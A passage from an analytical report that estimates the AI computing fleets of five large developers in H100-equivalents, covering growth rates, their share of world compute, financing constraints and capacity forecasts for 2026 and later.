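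Cross-checks can also be wrong. Epoch AI tested its estimate of CoreWeave's running fleet, 781,000 H100e, by applying the ratio of computing power to electricity at Abilene. The result was 734,000 H100e, close to the estimate. But the check assumed that about 510,000 H100e at Abilene used 590 MW of IT power, and Epoch's newer data gives 412 MW for the same chips. The higher figure was probably facility power. With 412 MW, the check gives about 1.05 million H100e, a third more than the estimate. The two ratios should differ anyway, because CoreWeave has many older Hoppers and Abilene has only Blackwells.

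### Disclosures that would narrow the intervals

Ordinary company reporting can make estimates more precise, as it does for CoreWeave, which has published GPU counts and reports its power capacity every quarter. Epoch AI's 90% interval for all the chips CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025 is 811,000 to 866,000 H100e, with the top only 7% above the bottom. That interval is probably too narrow because it covers only the errors Epoch modeled, but even if it were three times as wide, it would be narrower than the interval for any of the five developers.

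For DeepMind, the most useful disclosure would be its share of Google's AI computing power. If that share were known to be 46%, the estimate would range from 1.2 to 2.1 million H100e, rather than the current 1.0 to 2.5 million, because the number of chips Google was running would still be uncertain. Alphabet would also have to say whether the percentage refers to money, electricity or computing speed, which it hasn't done for Google Cloud's half.

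If Meta disclosed the equivalent percentage, the range for its lab would narrow to about 0.8 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents. Meta's existing disclosures help less. Epoch AI notes that the company reported about $30 billion of binding commitments for 2026, but these combine cloud contracts with other purchases, so they set only a loose upper limit on its rentals.

OpenAI could remove the low end of its range by stating that its 1.9 GW is IT power. A count of its chips by type would help more, because analysts would no longer need to convert power into chips. SpaceXAI's interval is already narrow. The main gaps are the number of chips it rented and its capacity on December 31, 2025. SpaceX has published the capacity of its own sites for the end of March 2026 but not for that date.

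Anthropic could narrow its range most by publishing its power capacity. If it confirmed 1,377 MW of IT power, the range would shrink from 0.8–1.7 million H100e to about 1.0–1.4 million, and the remaining uncertainty would come from its mix of chips. Forlini reports that around the end of September 2026, Anthropic began signing purchase commitments and leases for data centers of its own, with $125.2 billion of rent over five years. Estimates based only on what it pays cloud companies will become less complete, because they would miss the chips in those data centers.

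## How fast the fleets are growing

The five American developers together had about 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 and about 6.1 million a year later. That is 4.2 times as much, or a doubling about every six months. The table divides each developer's end-2025 estimate from Epoch AI by the one for end-2024 and converts the result to a doubling time:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(growth over the year)

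| Developer | Growth in 2025 | Doubling time | Rough 90% range of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7-fold | 4.8 months | 3.4–9.5 |
| OpenAI | 4.5-fold | 5.5 months | 3.0–6.7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 4.0-fold | 6.0 months | 1.7–9.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.8-fold | 6.3 months | 1.7–8.3 |
| SpaceXAI | 3.1-fold | 7.3 months | 2.5–3.9 |

The ranges are wide because a growth rate combines the errors of two estimates. The ranges assume that each estimate is lognormal, as in the ranking above, and that the errors for the two years are independent. Under these assumptions, there is a 91% chance that OpenAI grew faster than SpaceXAI and a 72% chance that Anthropic grew faster than OpenAI. For SpaceXAI, these figures use the higher of Epoch's two totals for the end of 2025, 635,000 H100e.

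Some of these ranges are too wide because they assume that the errors in the two years' estimates are independent. If OpenAI's power figures describe facility power in both years, both estimates fall by a similar factor and the growth rate hardly changes. DeepMind's growth rate would also hardly change if its share of Google's chips was wrong by the same proportion each year. Errors in Anthropic's two estimates would not cancel in this way, because the estimates come from different kinds of evidence.

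The estimated growth rate can also depend on the method. Epoch's alternative estimates for OpenAI, based on cloud bills, are close to the power-based estimate for 2025 but higher than the one for 2024, so they imply 3.2-fold growth instead of 4.5-fold.

### More power and better chips

OpenAI's total computing power grew 4.5-fold, the product of two increases. Its power capacity rose 3.2-fold, from 0.6 to 1.9 GW. Its computing power per megawatt rose 1.4-fold, from about 640 to 920 H100e, because most of the chips it added were Blackwells.

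The gain from better chips will probably be smaller in 2026. A megawatt of GB200s or GB300s provides about 1,175 H100e on average. If OpenAI adds only those chips and reaches 5 or 6 GW, its whole fleet will average about 1,080 to 1,090 H100e per megawatt, 1.2 times the 2025 figure. Growing 4.5-fold again would then take nearly four times as much power. A larger gain would require many chips from Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

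### The share of the world's computing power

The world total roughly tripled in 2025, from 6.7 million to 20 million H100e sold. The five developers' fleets grew faster, so their share of the total rose from about 22% to 31%.

Their share of the chips in operation was higher. With a one-quarter lag between sale and use, they had 38% of the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025. With a two-quarter lag, they had about 47% of 12 million, even though the longer lag also lowers the estimates for DeepMind and Meta's lab. Epoch AI likewise concluded in May 2026 that they probably used less than half. It said the rest likely went to smaller language model developers and to uses such as video generation, biology, robotics and recommender systems.

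Developers can therefore grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI illustrates how long this headroom could last. Suppose two developers have a fifth of the world's computing power and quadruple their fleets every year, while the world total triples. Each year their share is multiplied by 4 ÷ 3, so after *t* years it is:

share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

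The share doubles to 40% in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. The starting point is realistic, since OpenAI and Anthropic had about 18% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025, assuming a one-quarter lag. The growth rates matter more:

| Two developers' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years to double a 20% share | Years to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 | 5.6 |
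| 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 3.8 | 8.8 |

No two companies will get every chip, so their growth would have to slow before the dates in the last column. They would reach the limit even sooner if other developers grow as fast. The five developers' combined share would rise from 38% to 100% in just over three years at the rates in the first row.

After that, the leading developers could grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI estimates that AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so buying four times as much computing power each year takes about three times as much money. At that rate, spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would grow to more than $9 trillion in 2029, over a quarter of the US economy. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI greatly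 speeds up the economy. The fleets would keep growing even if spending stayed constant, because developers would add chips every year and newer chips are faster.

### What could slow growth sooner

Developers could run short of money before they run short of chips. From 2026 to 2030, OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in, according to a company presentation described in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). It expects about $36 billion in revenue for 2026, less than the $50 billion it planned to spend on computing that year.

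Anthropic warns in its prospectus that some of its suppliers need outside loans to buy chips, and that capacity may arrive late or not at all if they can't borrow. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes this passage alongside an October post by Elon Musk, who wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue from sources other than AI data centers. Musk has a business interest here, since SpaceX competes with many of those companies to rent out chips.

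Epoch AI was more optimistic in August. After studying nearly $50 billion of loans for Anthropic's expansion, much of it arranged before the company's revenue surged, it concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. But most of the loans depend on a stronger company's promise to cover losses. Broadcom backs $30 billion of the $34.5 billion loan for TPUs in case Anthropic stops paying. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support pays 8.5%. Investors will lend to Anthropic without such a promise, but so far only a small part of the money and at a higher interest rate. The loans are good evidence that financing was available in early 2026, but weaker evidence about the market now that lenders have become more cautious.

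Difficulty getting power and permits causes delays that money can't quickly fix. SemiAnalysis expects one Oracle site to open only in 2029 because the site lacks a gas pipeline and faces burdensome regulation, but finds that other data centers are on schedule. Politics may also cause delays. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI discussed revising its expected capacity for 2027 after candidates who favor restricting data centers won in the November elections.

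Demand is the main reason to expect growth to continue. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the start of 2026 to more than $65 billion seven months later. Parekh cites estimates that opening a 245 MW site in Louisiana one month early could bring Anthropic $1.3 billion in extra revenue, while leasing the chips would cost about $200 million. Those estimates assume that every chip serves paying customers, but Anthropic uses much of its computing power for research. Even a third of that revenue would be about twice the cost of leasing the chips.

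### OpenAI at the end of 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was spending at an annual rate of $24.4 billion at the start of the year. If that rate grew by a constant percentage, it would have to reach about $89 billion by December for the year's spending to total $50 billion.

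The fleet's size depends on the rental price. At $1.60 per H100e-hour, roughly what OpenAI paid at the end of 2025, $89 billion a year would rent 6.4 million H100e. It would rent 5.1 million at $2.00 and 4.1 million at $2.50. Rental prices had risen about 30% by May, so $2.00 is a reasonable middle value. Long contracts may have protected OpenAI from part of the increase, but it probably added most of its fleet during 2026.

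Forecasts of power capacity give a similar answer. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year. If that is IT power and all the new capacity runs Blackwells, OpenAI's fleet would be:

- At 5 GW: 1.74 million + (3,100 MW × 1,175) = about 5.4 million H100e
- At 6 GW: 1.74 million + (4,100 MW × 1,175) = about 6.6 million H100e

If the forecasts refer to facility power, a PUE of 1.3 reduces the range to 4.0–4.9 million. Epoch AI thought the forecasts implied about fourfold growth, to 7 million H100e. That looks too high, because even with 6 GW of IT power, each new megawatt would have to provide about 1,275 H100e, more than either the GB200 or the GB300 does.

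Most of this evidence falls between 4 and 6.5 million H100e, with a middle value of about 5 million. At that value, OpenAI's fleet would have grown nearly threefold in 2026, more slowly than in 2025.

### Anthropic at the end of 2026

Forecasts for Anthropic vary more. OpenAI's memo predicted 3 to 4 GW, but the construction newsletter Measured AI more recently projected 5 GW, in October, according to Parekh. The conversion below assumes that each megawatt added in 2026 provides 1,100 H100e, since Anthropic's new chips include Trainiums, which provide less per megawatt than Blackwells, and TPUv7s, which provide more.

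| Evidence | IT power or spending rate | H100e at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's memo | 3–4 GW | 3.0–4.1 million |
| Measured AI, if it means IT power | 5 GW | 5.2 million |
| Measured AI, if it means facility power | 3.7 GW | 3.8 million |
| Payments due under contracts | $55 billion a year | 3.1–3.7 million |

The facility power row uses the ratio at the Louisiana site, which needs 330 MW to deliver 245 MW of usable computing capacity. That reading would make Measured AI's projection consistent with the memo.

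The last row uses Anthropic's commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Anthropic's computing costs were $9.86 billion in the third quarter. They would total $70.7 billion over those 12 months if they grew by about a quarter every three months, which would put the annual rate at about $55 billion at the end of December. The third-quarter fleet of 2.2 to 2.7 million H100e implies an average price of $1.70 to $2.05 per H100e-hour. Dividing the December rate by those prices gives the range in the table.

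This estimate could be too low, because Anthropic can buy more than it has committed to, or too high, because some of the payments are for equipment and infrastructure that will last for years. A fleet of 3 to 5 million H100e seems likely, probably in the lower half of that range. Reaching 5.2 million would require roughly doubling the fleet between mid-August and December.

The middle values of 5 million for OpenAI and 3.5 million for Anthropic add up to 8.5 million H100e. If chip sales follow their recent trend, about 42 million H100e will be in operation worldwide at the end of 2026, again assuming a one-quarter lag. The two developers would have about 20% of that total, compared with 18% a year earlier. The ranges allow a share from 17% to 27%, so it isn't clear that their share will rise much in 2026.

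### Plans for later years

OpenAI's plans imply its power capacity will grow more slowly. It expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI calculates that 12 GW at the end of that year would mean growing 2.5-fold a year from 2025. Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B* reports a projection of 30 GW by 2030. Growing from 12 GW at the end of 2027 to 30 GW at the end of 2030 would take only 36% a year, though more efficient chips would make computing power grow faster.

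OpenAI's spending plans show a similar slowdown. In July, it presented plans for about $856 billion of spending on computing and infrastructure from 2026 through 2030. If it spends $50 billion of that in 2026, its spending will triple that year and then have to grow by about 65% a year. In February, OpenAI had given investors a target of about $600 billion. Stan notes that the two figures may not cover the same costs, so part of the increase could come from counting different costs.

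Measured AI projects that Anthropic will have 9.5 GW in 2027 and more than 15 GW in 2028. Its capacity would grow 1.9-fold in 2027 and about 1.6-fold in 2028.

### From a contract to running chips

Announced capacity can be years away from use. According to The Information, people in the data center industry joke about "bragawatts". A gigawatt in an announcement may be at any of four stages:

| Stage | What exists | Example |
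|---|---|---|
| Contracted | A signed agreement, often with conditions | About 15 GW for Anthropic as of October 2026 |
| Under construction | A site with unfinished buildings or power supply | The 245 MW Louisiana site, due to open in the second quarter of 2027 |
| Powered | A finished building with electricity, which may have no chips yet | CoreWeave's new sites in late 2025, which it filled with chips within weeks |
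| In use | Installed chips doing work | OpenAI's first two buildings at Abilene at the end of 2025 |

An estimate of a developer's current fleet should count only the capacity already in use. In mid-August 2026, Anthropic was using perhaps 2.2 to 2.7 GW, less than a fifth of the capacity it had contracted by October.

A contract's length doesn't show when it begins, either. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the cloud company TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457 MW of AMD chips over six years. The deal dates from mid-November, so it probably adds little or nothing to OpenAI's fleet by the end of 2026.

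Anthropic agreed in April to spend more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 GW of computing capacity from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Even at $0.80 per H100e-hour, 5 GW of Trainium2s would cost about $26 billion a year, so $100 billion would pay for less than four years. The 5 GW is therefore better read as a ceiling than as capacity Anthropic has committed to pay for throughout the decade.

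### OpenAI's Ohio lease

In August 2026, OpenAI leased a campus in Pike County, Ohio, for 20 years from SB Energy, a SoftBank company. The site will have at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure (Deutscher, 2026), but the computing equipment will get only about 8 GW (OpenAI, 2026). Using 10 GW to estimate the number of chips would therefore produce a figure about 25% too high.

OpenAI expects the first 800 MW, a tenth of the total, in 2028, and construction will continue through 2032. This first part can mostly use existing electrical infrastructure, but the rest needs new power plants and transmission lines. The project also depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing. OpenAI starts paying only when capacity becomes available.

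The Ohio campus adds nothing to an estimate for 2026, but at the efficiency of a GB200, its first 800 MW would support about 1 million H100e, more than half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The full 8 GW would support nearly 10 million. Chips installed in 2028 or later should be more efficient. Both figures would double at the 2,500 H100e per megawatt that Epoch AI assumes for Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029.

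### Anthropic's $900 billion

Anthropic's November prospectus lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. EconoTimes breaks them down by date:

| Period | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | 8% |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | 42% |
| After 2030, mostly by 2045 | $449.3 billion | 50% |

Half of the money therefore covers years after 2030. Of these figures, only the $70.7 billion helps much in estimating the fleet at the end of 2026.

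The later amounts are also less certain. An earlier version of the filing classed $213.8 billion of its $895.4 billion total as conditional or open to termination. Only $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion was due by September 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's agreement with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda doesn't secure a lease for its facility.

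Some agreements require payment even for idle capacity, so firm commitments don't guarantee that Anthropic will use the chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand is weak.

### A promise that has come due

Most of these plans are too recent to check, but the deadline for Sam Altman's forecast of "well over 1 million GPUs" has passed. OpenAI roughly met the forecast, if its own power figure is right. Altman made it only five months before the deadline, when suppliers had probably already ordered many of the chips.

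The plan reported in 2025 for 400,000 GB200s at Abilene took longer. The campus had about 200,000 Blackwells running a year after the report and about 300,000 in September 2026.
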